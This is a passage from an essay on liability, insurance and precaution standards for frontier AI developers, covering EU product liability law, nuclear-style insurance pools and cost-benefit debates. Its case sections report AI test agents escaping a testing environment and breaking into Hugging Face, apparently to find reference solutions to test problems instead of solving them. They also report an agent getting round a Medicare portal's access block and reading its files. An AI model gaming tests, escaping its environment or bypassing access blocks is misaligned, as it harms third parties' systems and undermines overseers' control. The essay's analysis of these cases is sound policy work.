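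A high enough price can still stop an activity, as a ban would, but it leaves the decision to the company, which can look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk or wait until one exists. The more serious difficulty is that no one can estimate the $50 million very well. Developers who overestimate the danger will hold back useful models, and those who underestimate it will release harmful ones. Regulators have to guess too, and Weil points out that they must do it earlier, before any system has failed.

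All of this assumes that the release is permissible if the developer takes due care. If it isn't, the developer would still owe the hospitals compensation, but paying it would not make the release permissible.

### The European Union's product liability rules

European law has moved part of the way towards strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the EU's product liability rules, expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect whether or not it was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the EU market or enter service from that date, as corrected by the Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

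The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI. It has since withdrawn the proposal, so anyone whose claim falls outside the product rules has to rely mainly on national law.

A claimant under the European Union rules must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. This is hard to apply to a frontier model, because nobody has settled how safe people are entitled to expect one to be. But the rules give claimants considerable help with proof. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence, and if it fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity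 makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

Even so, a careful developer could avoid liability under the directive in several ways. The hospitals couldn't claim under it, because it compensates only natural persons. It covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. A patient whose treatment failed during the shutdown could claim, but the hospital group would have to sue under national law.

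The developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This is harder than proving due care, because a reasonable company might well miss a defect that a determined expert could have found. The defence could still be generous to frontier AI developers, since even they can't fully explain how their models work. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defence. They may also deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies doing so, and frontier models seem a reasonable candidate.

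A software company's other defences are limited. It is still liable for a defect that appeared after release if the cause was an update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control. It can't pay less because a hacker contributed to the damage, or limit by contract what it owes an injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it later. If the liable companies are insolvent, a member state may pay victims through a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't rely on public money.

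### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test measured how well agents could find and exploit flaws in software. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for reference solutions to the test problems instead of solving them. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests. So the company's loss was probably mostly the work of investigating the attack and securing its systems.

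Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs) explains that the computing power was for developers and researchers to build better defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Delangue later told CNN that talks were going well, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight, according to a Russian-language report of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). There is no public record of OpenAI paying anything.

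The $100 million looks more like a contribution to future precautions than a measure of damages. Delangue didn't present it as the cost of the break-in, and much of the benefit would go to people outside Hugging Face. OpenAI might have good reason to contribute, but the justification would have to be something other than Hugging Face's loss.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's anti-hacking law. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group is seeking an injunction and that, as far as it knows, it was not itself hacked. The group claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls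 the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, not all of which were attacks. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe 80 × $2,500 = $200,000, though the court might count them differently. Such a penalty would punish the company but would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

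No court has yet decided either case, and California's won't show what a careful developer owes, because the state alleges carelessness. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used an insecure environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (2026) reports a complaint by OpenAI's spokesman that the state had singled out his company over a problem that other major AI firms share. That is a poor defence, since a whole industry can be careless. But if every firm had the same problem despite taking real care, that would help to show that the danger is inherent in the work, which Weil's argument for strict liability depends on.

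Now suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, including isolating the test properly and watching the agents closely, but they escaped through a flaw nobody could have been expected to find. It would owe Hugging Face nothing in negligence. The anti-hacking claim would be difficult too, because the part of the law the nonprofit relies on covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. California's rule against blaming the AI doesn't obviously mean that a company knew about access it didn't expect.

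Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe the cost of the investigation and repairs, and any business that Hugging Face lost as a result. The comparison with the tiger is about as close here as it gets, because OpenAI was deliberately testing its agents' ability to attack software, and they escaped and attacked software outside the test. But a court used to cases about flying rubble might not accept a computer intrusion as the right kind of harm, so a legislature that wanted to cover intrusions would do well to name them in the law. The European directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it doesn't compensate companies. OpenAI could also claim the exemption for products that never reached the market, since the agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model.

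The agents used two flaws in Hugging Face's software. If an ordinarily careful platform would have fixed them, it might be fair for Hugging Face to bear part of the loss, just as it might be fair for the hospitals to bear part of theirs if they had kept no backups. But nearly all software has flaws, so having one is a weak reason to make a victim bear the loss.

### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending when the site blocked its access to some information, and it found a way round the block. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent then read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.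 OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or deleted anything, and officials rated the impact as low.

The known costs are those of responding to the breach. Cybersecurity staff checked it and searched for others, the agency took the portal offline, and a technical team began fixing the code. No payment, offer of money or claim for damages is on the public record. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he also promised immediate notification of breaches and closer monitoring. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is considering whether the company broke Australian law.

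If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution before the breach, it would again owe nothing in negligence. Under strict liability, it would owe the reasonable cost of the response if the law counted that cost as compensable harm. The portal was a dated system, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. OpenAI would not owe the full cost of that move, because paying it would leave the government better off than it was before the breach.

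OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach could make it liable in negligence even if the breach itself had been nobody's fault. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't email the agency until 10 September. A company that took every reasonable precaution would have sent the warning sooner, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should have. But a negligence claim requires a loss, and nobody has reported any damage that an earlier warning would have prevented.

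Honoré's remark that an apology will often be enough fits this case better than the hospitals', because the damage was slight. But Australian taxpayers still paid for the clean-up, though they did nothing to cause it. Kwon's company says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents, so a bill for some weeks of public servants' time would hardly discourage it from building models.

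## Insurance and payment before the harm

OpenAI could easily pay for the damage from the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. But a much larger disaster might kill the people with the strongest claims to compensation and cost more than any developer owns. If a promise to pay afterwards is worth little in such a case, developers may owe something before any harm occurs.

### Why paying afterwards can fail

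In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". After human extinction nobody would be left to sue, and other disasters might leave survivors but no working courts. The courts could survive an accident that killed a million people, but the damages would bankrupt the company, and the victims' families would collect only a small part of what it owed them.

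A company is judgment-proof if it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover. Suppose an uninsured developer has $100 billion in assets, and its models have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss.

- The expected loss to the public is 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year.
- The developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.
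- It therefore expects to pay $100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1 per cent of the loss it risks.

When a disaster is too large for the developer to pay for, victims bear part of the loss even if the law makes the developer strictly liable for all of it. Bazargan's formula also left victims with part of their loss, but that was because a careful developer was only slightly responsible for it.

The shortfall also gives the developer less financial reason to be careful. Suppose a safety measure would cost $200 million a year and halve the risk. The public's expected loss would fall by $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment would fall by only $50 million, so it would save money by skipping the measure. A conscientious developer would adopt it anyway, but if the disaster still happened, that developer could pay only a hundredth of the loss.

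### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges many customers a premium and pays those who suffer a loss. Each policy has a limit on how much the insurer will pay and exclusions for causes of loss it won't cover. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 billion accident, and one company's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Together they will have one accident every ten years on average. If each pays $10 million a year (1 per cent of $1 billion), they raise $1 billion in ten years. But the accident could happen in the first year, so the insurer needs its own capital, and it charges each developer more than $10 million to cover the cost of that capital and its other expenses.

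Jeremy Waldron's essay *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) helps explain why this is fairer than leaving one company with the bill. In his example, a shop's sale sign momentarily distracts two drivers, Fate and Fortune. Fate hits a motorcyclist, Hurt, and owes him millions of dollars. Fortune is just as careless but hits nobody and owes nothing. Waldron finds it hard to see how a moment's inattention, which nearly every driver is guilty of at some time, could justify such a large debt.

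Hurt still needs the money. If Fate and Fortune both pay insurance premiums, Hurt gets his damages and neither driver faces ruin. New Zealand goes further, with a public scheme that has paid accident victims since 1974. In return, victims have mostly lost the right to sue over their injuries.

A developer that took due care has a stronger complaint than Fate about a ruinous debt, because it wasn't careless. But the complaint is about being ruined, so it is much easier to justify charging the developer a steady premium for a risk it chose to run.

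Some developers wouldn't buy insurance unless they had to. A company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway gains little by buying cover beyond the value of its own assets. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A compulsory premium makes them pay now, based on someone else's estimate of the risk. Compulsory insurance also stops safer companies from dropping out. If they did, the insurer would be left with the worst risks and premiums would rise.

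*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers to carry high-limit insurance for specific catastrophic risks. It would not let them meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. That restriction makes sense because a captive's money comes mostly from the company and may add little to what victims could already collect from it.

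### What insurers will cover

Insurers are far from offering cover on that scale. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of the AI risk they carry is in older policies that don't mention AI. Because nobody thought to exclude it, an injury that an AI agent caused might be covered by a general liability policy. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

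Insurers have begun to close that gap. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, filed optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers such as W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats this retreat as a problem for businesses that want to use AI, but it is also a problem for anyone those businesses injure.

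Other policies cover AI explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one that Armilla launched in April 2025, with a limit raised to $25 million the following January, and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with a limit of $50 million. The paper compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions. Insurers had taken some public position on 461 of the possible combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 52.7 per cent of these, excluded it in 19.7 per cent and left the matter unclear in 27.5 per cent.

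Those figures probably overstate the available coverage, because they count what insurers advertise, and the contracts may be narrower. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only models the customer has listed in advance, and only for the listed use. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

A $50 million policy would cover 0.0005 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that cover on that scale is not available.

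Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before its IPO, saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list many risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what insurers say. Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short once, on a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

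Insurers also have difficulty covering losses that are linked. In the example of the ten developers, one company's accident didn't affect the others' chances of having one. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the general-purpose models that businesses buy access to, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that protects insurers against losses that accumulate this way.

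A law that required cover for the full $10 trillion would therefore amount to a ban. That might be right if insurers had studied the risk and judged it too great, but they may be refusing because they can't tell how great it is, which is weaker evidence against the activity. A more modest law could require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, and raise the amount as the market grows. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together. Cover of that size would pay for losses like the hospitals' $50 million, but only a small part of the largest losses.

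### Sharing the largest losses

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Weil's critics suggested as a model for AI, divides the cost of an accident among several parties, up to the cap on liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
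|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to 95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance and the pool | The same owners | Up to 95 × $7.9 million ≈ $750 million |
| Further relief | Taxpayers, if Congress decides to help | No fixed amount |

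Owners of single-reactor sites pay an average of about $1.1 million a year for private insurance. Reactor owners pay into the industry pool only when an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, and they then owe an equal share for each large reactor they own (Congressional Research Service, 2025). So the owner of a well-run reactor could owe $158 million for an accident at someone else's.

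The claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were far too small to test the pool. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of the $140 million then available from private insurance.

When plant owners share a debt, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Trout describes an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects reactors and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

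Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier AI, owned by the developers, who would cover one another's losses. There are far fewer developers than reactors, so each would owe more. If five companies had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, which the richest could probably pay. But even the roughly $16 billion that Price-Anderson guarantees would cover only 0.16 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Investors could add some money by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

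In the 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so victims would get more than they otherwise would if the law set the cap well above a company's assets and required the company to insure up to that amount. With a cap of $200 billion, a figure Trout mentions, the expected payment in the example would double to $200 million a year, or 2 per cent of the expected loss. Trout argues that a much higher cap would make developers do less without making them more careful, but they should do less if the risk outweighs the benefits.

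Someone still has to bear losses above the cap. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the final layer of Price-Anderson, but according to the Commission, Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help, which is a fairly weak guarantee for people living near a reactor.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making the state the insurer of last resort. The government would cover developers' liability for disasters too large for private insurers, and anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for riskier runs. By contrast, the government used to charge nuclear operators according to a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower an operator's fee.

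To set the fees, the government would survey independent experts and the developers. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests the government could ignore a company's own answers when it calculates that company's fee. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most of the others do.

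If the developer in the example trained one model a year, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 billion, given the experts' estimate of a 0.1 per cent annual chance of disaster. At 0.01 per cent the fee would be $1 billion, and at 1 per cent it would be $100 billion, which is everything the company owns. A scoring method can reward experts for giving honest estimates, but those estimates will still be unreliable if none of the experts knows how likely a disaster is.

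*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation can also leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout's fee largely answers this objection if it matches the expected loss, because developers then pay for the risk in advance. A lower fee would be a subsidy, which is how Trout and colleagues describe the American backstop for terrorism insurance. The government set up that backstop after the September 2001 attacks and charges no comparable fee for it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds more support for full state backing when the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

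Governments' ability to pay is also limited. A $10 trillion loss is about a third of what the United States produces in a year, and Trout concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. The fee could discourage dangerous training runs, as a tax would, but it couldn't insure anyone against those risks.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would instead rely on the punitive damages he proposes for near-catastrophes. In a lawsuit over a smaller accident, the court would make the developer pay for the disaster that didn't happen, in addition to the victim's loss.

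He imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the calculation would be:

- 1/10,000 × 1 million = 100 expected deaths from the smaller disaster.
- 1/1,000,000 × 8 billion = 8,000 expected deaths from extinction.
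- 8,100 × $10 million = $81 billion.

Weil would add more of this sum to the damages for an accident if the precautions that would have prevented it would also have made the disaster less likely. He would also reward developers for buying insurance. Courts would start by assuming that coverage is limited to a fairly low amount, and he understands that the largest policies now cover about $10 billion. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of losses above that amount.

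The developer with $100 billion in assets could just about pay the $81 billion. But suppose only one in five such releases leads to an accident that anyone can sue over. To make developers pay for the risk on average, the damages would have to be five times as high, or $405 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. So the method works only if warning accidents are fairly common.

Trout doubts that courts will find many suitable accidents. Trout also thinks the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process and that courts' estimates of the risk would vary wildly. Companies might learn so little from the awards about which dangers to reduce that hiring good lawyers would seem a better investment than improving safety.

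Weil replies that jury errors don't matter much unless juries consistently award too much or too little, because companies respond to the damages they expect. That may be right about incentives, but it is less convincing about fairness, because a company that pays ten times what it should gets nothing back when a jury awards too little against its rival.

American courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful developer wouldn't owe them. If the law allowed them anyway, "punitive" would be a misleading name, because the developer would be paying for a risk rather than for wrongdoing. Giving all the money to the victim of the small accident would also be odd. If an escaped agent does $20 million of damage, the company it attacked has no better claim to the other $81 billion than anyone else the release put in danger. A legislature could avoid this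 by sending the extra money to a public fund.

### Paying for the risk itself

These proposals would charge companies for disasters that may never happen. The philosopher David McCarthy gives a reason this could be just. In *Liability and Risk* (1996) and a later article, he argues that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them, and that someone who infringes a right normally owes compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this theory and describe several ways to pay the compensation. To compare these methods, suppose a developer exposes a clinic to a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million.

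- Under the Direct Payment rule, the developer pays the clinic the expected cost, $100,000, whether or not the loss occurs.
- Under the Natural Lottery rule, it pays $1 million if the loss occurs and nothing otherwise.
- Under the Risk Proportionality rule, it pays only if the loss occurs, and pays a share that matches its share of the total risk. If it created half the risk, it owes $500,000.
- Under the Hybrid rule, which Handfield and Pisciotta add, it owes $100,000 towards compensating whoever actually suffers harm from risks of this kind.

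The Natural Lottery rule works much like ordinary tort law, but McCarthy explains it differently. As soon as the developer exposes the clinic to the risk, the clinic gains a valuable guarantee that the developer will make good any loss. That guarantee fully compensates the clinic for the risk, so the clinic has no complaint if no accident happens and it receives no money.

A company's guarantee covers only what the company can pay. The developer with $100 billion effectively guarantees 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, so by McCarthy's reasoning it owes the public something more, such as insurance, even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

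This explains how someone who never causes any harm can have a duty to insure. Fortune has no injury to pay for, but the premium pays for a guarantee that Fortune owed to everyone on the road. This is compatible with McMahan's view that only the motorist whose car is out of control is liable to be killed. Killing the lucky motorist would protect nobody, whereas the lucky motorist's insurance protects people before anyone knows who will crash. A developer could give future victims the same security without an insurance policy by putting enough money in a trust for them.

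The Hybrid rule similarly justifies the nuclear industry's pool. An owner whose reactor never has an accident imposes the same kind of risk as one whose reactor does, but has better luck. Under the rule, though, people pay according to the risk they impose, so the owners of safer reactors should pay less than the equal shares that Price-Anderson requires.

The Risk Proportionality rule is useful when nobody can trace a harm to its source. Suppose the release of a model raises the number of serious cyberattacks on hospitals from ten a year to fifteen. No hospital can prove that its attack was one of the extra five, so each might lose in court. Under this rule the developer would pay a third of every hospital's loss. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a similar case, in which exposure to a chemical raises people's chance of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent.

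### The dispute over negligence law

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that theories of this kind can't explain why negligence law makes people pay for carelessness, or why it bases damages on the victim's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta answer the point about damages with the Natural Lottery rule, since a guarantee against the actual loss fully compensates for the risk. To explain the role of carelessness, they suggest the theory could count people as imposing a risk only if they breach a duty of care.

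That reply makes the theory fit negligence law, but it also means that a careful developer imposes no risk and owes nothing. Handfield and Pisciotta themselves call the assumption that careful people impose no risk "something of a legal fiction". Burri's definition, on which careful work can still impose a risk, would be better. Under it, a careful developer owes something for the danger its precautions don't remove. So does a careful driver, but drivers mostly impose similar risks on one another and usually have to carry insurance already.

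Another objection draws on Stephen Perry, who argues that a risk is not a harm. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger and the gun doesn't fire. The position of the bullet may have guaranteed that result before he pulled the trigger, so it is hard to say how the stranger was harmed. If negligence law should compensate only for harms, she is owed nothing. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that she may not have been harmed, but deny that only harms can call for compensation. In their view, the player wronged her by doing something that might, for all he knew, have killed her.

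They also concede that a theory about causing harm describes existing negligence law better than theirs does, because courts don't normally award damages for risk alone. That advantage matters less for reforming the law. If a disaster would leave no court able to award damages, a theory that explains only what courts do afterwards can't be used to determine what a developer owes now.

### Whether paying can make a risk permissible

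Quong would reject McCarthy's starting point, but Quong's remarks about tigers suggest that developing frontier AI may be permissible only with some arrangement to compensate victims. Insurance could be that arrangement.

Payment alone can't be enough to make imposing a risk permissible. If someone points a revolver at a stranger with one of its six chambers loaded and pulls the trigger, the expected cost is about $1.7 million, valuing a life at $10 million. Giving the stranger a cheque for that amount wouldn't make pulling the trigger permissible.

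Asking people first would help, as with the woman exposed to radiation. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that buying someone's agreement may differ from exposing her without it and paying her afterwards. A frontier developer can't ask everyone. In the example, the expected loss of $10 billion a year comes to $1.25 for each of 8 billion people. Some of them would take the money and others would refuse the risk at any price, but the developer would expose them all.

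Payment is more relevant when people can reasonably be expected to accept a risk and object only to bearing its cost. The hospitals might have little complaint about the release of a useful model with a small chance of shutting down their computers if they could count on getting their $50 million back. Otherwise, they could fairly object that the developer was running its business at their expense. So for accidents that money can repair, it may be wrong to develop frontier AI without insurance or enough money set aside, just as it is wrong to drive without insurance even in a well-maintained car.

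This reasoning is much weaker for deaths, and it fails for extinction. Paying Trout's fee in full every year would not settle whether a developer may risk everyone's life. If it may not, it should stop, and until it does, it owes the people it endangers insurance against the accidents that money can repair. Paying the premiums would not give it permission to continue.

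## The cost of precautions and the burden of regulation

Having insurance doesn't excuse anyone from taking care. A man who has drunk too much to drive has to find another way home, and pedestrians don't owe him the taxi fare, because staying sober is one of the duties of care that make driving permissible. Likewise, if it would be wrong to release a model without certain tests, the developer can't ask the public to pay for them. Those tests are part of the cost of the work, and we don't need a theory of liability to justify making the developer pay for them.

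It is harder to justify requiring care beyond that minimum. A driver could fit a softer bumper or give up driving at night. Either would make pedestrians safer, but he is allowed to drive without doing so, and if pedestrians want the bumper, they need a reason why he should be the one to buy it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about where the minimum ends, and we need to know that before asking what liability adds.

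### The same safety measure at two prices

Suppose, as before, that a developer's models carry a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Suppose also that the loss would consist of a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, and that a new safety measure would halve the risk.

- The public's expected loss falls by half of $10 billion, or $5 billion a year.
- Expected deaths fall by half of 0.001 × 1 million, or 500 a year.
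- If the measure costs $2 billion a year, each life saved costs $4 million, and society gains $3 billion overall.
- If it costs $8 billion a year, each life saved costs $16 million, and society loses $3 billion overall.

The cost-benefit standard requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The developer must therefore take the measure at $2 billion and may decline it at $8 billion. The legal scholar Gregory Keating opposes this standard but states its appeal fairly in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003). As he describes it, a reasonable person acts as a single rational person would if she bore both the costs and the benefits of the precaution. Someone who gives her own gains more weight than other people's losses is unreasonable. The calculation therefore counts the whole $10 trillion, not just the small part that the developer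 could ever pay.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.1 per cent figure for yearly risk. At $8 billion, the measure would pay for itself if the risk were above 0.16 per cent, since half of 0.16 per cent of $10 trillion is $8 billion. At $2 billion, it would stop paying for itself if the risk were below 0.04 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that closely, so a developer that declines the $8 billion measure because it costs more than its expected benefit is relying on precision it doesn't have.

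### Keating's stricter standards

Fried saw no workable alternative to adding up costs and benefits. Keating (2018) replies in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* that American law already contains two alternatives, and that both normally require more care than cost-benefit analysis does.

| Standard | How far a company must reduce the risk | At $2 billion | At $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
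| Cost-benefit | Until more care would cost more than the harm it prevents | Must take the measure | May decline it |
| Feasibility | As far as it can without endangering the long-term health of the activity | Must take the measure | Must take it if the industry can afford it |
| Safe level | Until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost | Must take the measure | Must take it, and may have to do more |

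The Clean Air Act uses the feasibility standard for hazardous air pollutants, requiring the largest reduction in emissions that regulators judge achievable after considering cost. A 1996 pesticide law uses the safe-level standard. It allows residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and regulators must leave an extra margin of safety for infants and children.

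Keating begins by distinguishing between risking your own life and risking someone else's. A person buying a car can sensibly compare the price of a collision-avoidance system with whatever else the money would buy. In *Negligent Wrongs*, a draft book chapter, Keating imagines someone who wants the danger of climbing K2 without the effort, and fits his car with an external fuel tank so that a minor bump could kill him. The explosion would kill other people too, so the choice isn't a private one. Cost-benefit analysis counts their deaths, but it weighs them against the driver's enjoyment as if one person enjoyed all the benefits and suffered all the losses.

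Such a sum can give the wrong answer, as an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon shows. Transmitting equipment has fallen on a technician during a live sports broadcast. He is in agony and may die, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for half an hour. If enough people are watching, their combined disappointment, measured by what they would pay to see the match, could outweigh his life. No viewer would lose anything remotely as important, and Keating thinks it would plainly be wrong to leave him there.

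The other part of the argument is that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits, because blindness or a lost limb hampers almost any life, while the value of a benefit depends on what a person wants to do. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* describes the judgement as one of "comparable value". A significant risk of devastating injury needs a justification of similar importance, such as saving lives, and a large number of small conveniences is not enough.

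The purpose of a model therefore matters. Keating compares two people driving at ninety miles an hour, one to reach the beach early and the other to get a critically ill passenger to hospital. They impose the same risk, but only the second has a good enough reason. If a model mainly makes advertising cheaper, the developer can hardly complain about spending $8 billion to save 500 lives a year. If the model would find treatments that save thousands of lives, and the expense would force the developer to abandon the model, Keating's own reasoning counts against requiring the precaution.

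Critics such as Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think that going beyond cost-benefit analysis is irrational. In the example, $8 billion would save 500 lives if spent on this measure, but 2,000 if spent on others that cost $4 million per life saved. Keating can answer that the developer wasn't going to spend the money on those other measures, and that the people it endangers have a claim on it that strangers don't. This is a good reply on behalf of one company's victims, but a weaker one when a government applies the same standard throughout the economy, because the money then comes out of other things that save lives.

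A more awkward problem is that a catastrophe can be terrible while each person's risk is small. If an accident that would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is one in 8 million. Halving that risk is worth very little to any individual. Keating's standards apply only to significant risks, and he compares what individuals stand to lose instead of adding everyone's losses together, so his argument could require less care against a catastrophe than cost-benefit analysis does. He mentions a lively debate about whether contractualism, the kind of moral theory he relies on, can "make the numbers count" in the right way. It is probably sensible to use the total loss to judge whether the risk is significant, and Keating's comparison to judge how much people may be made to spend on reducing it,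 although the first step brings back some of the adding up that he objects to.

His priority for avoiding harm also applies mainly to physical injury. If the $10 trillion were a financial loss, with no deaths, there would be little reason to go beyond cost-benefit analysis, and the developer could decline the $8 billion measure.

So when a disaster would kill people and a model's benefits are mostly convenience and profit, Keating gives a fairly good reason to require the expensive measure if frontier AI could survive the cost. The measure is then part of the minimum, and a developer that skips it isn't taking due care, whatever its degree of responsibility for the remaining risk.

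### Whether responsibility could require more

If Keating is wrong and cost-benefit analysis sets the minimum, could the developer still be obliged to spend the $8 billion because it is responsible for the risk?

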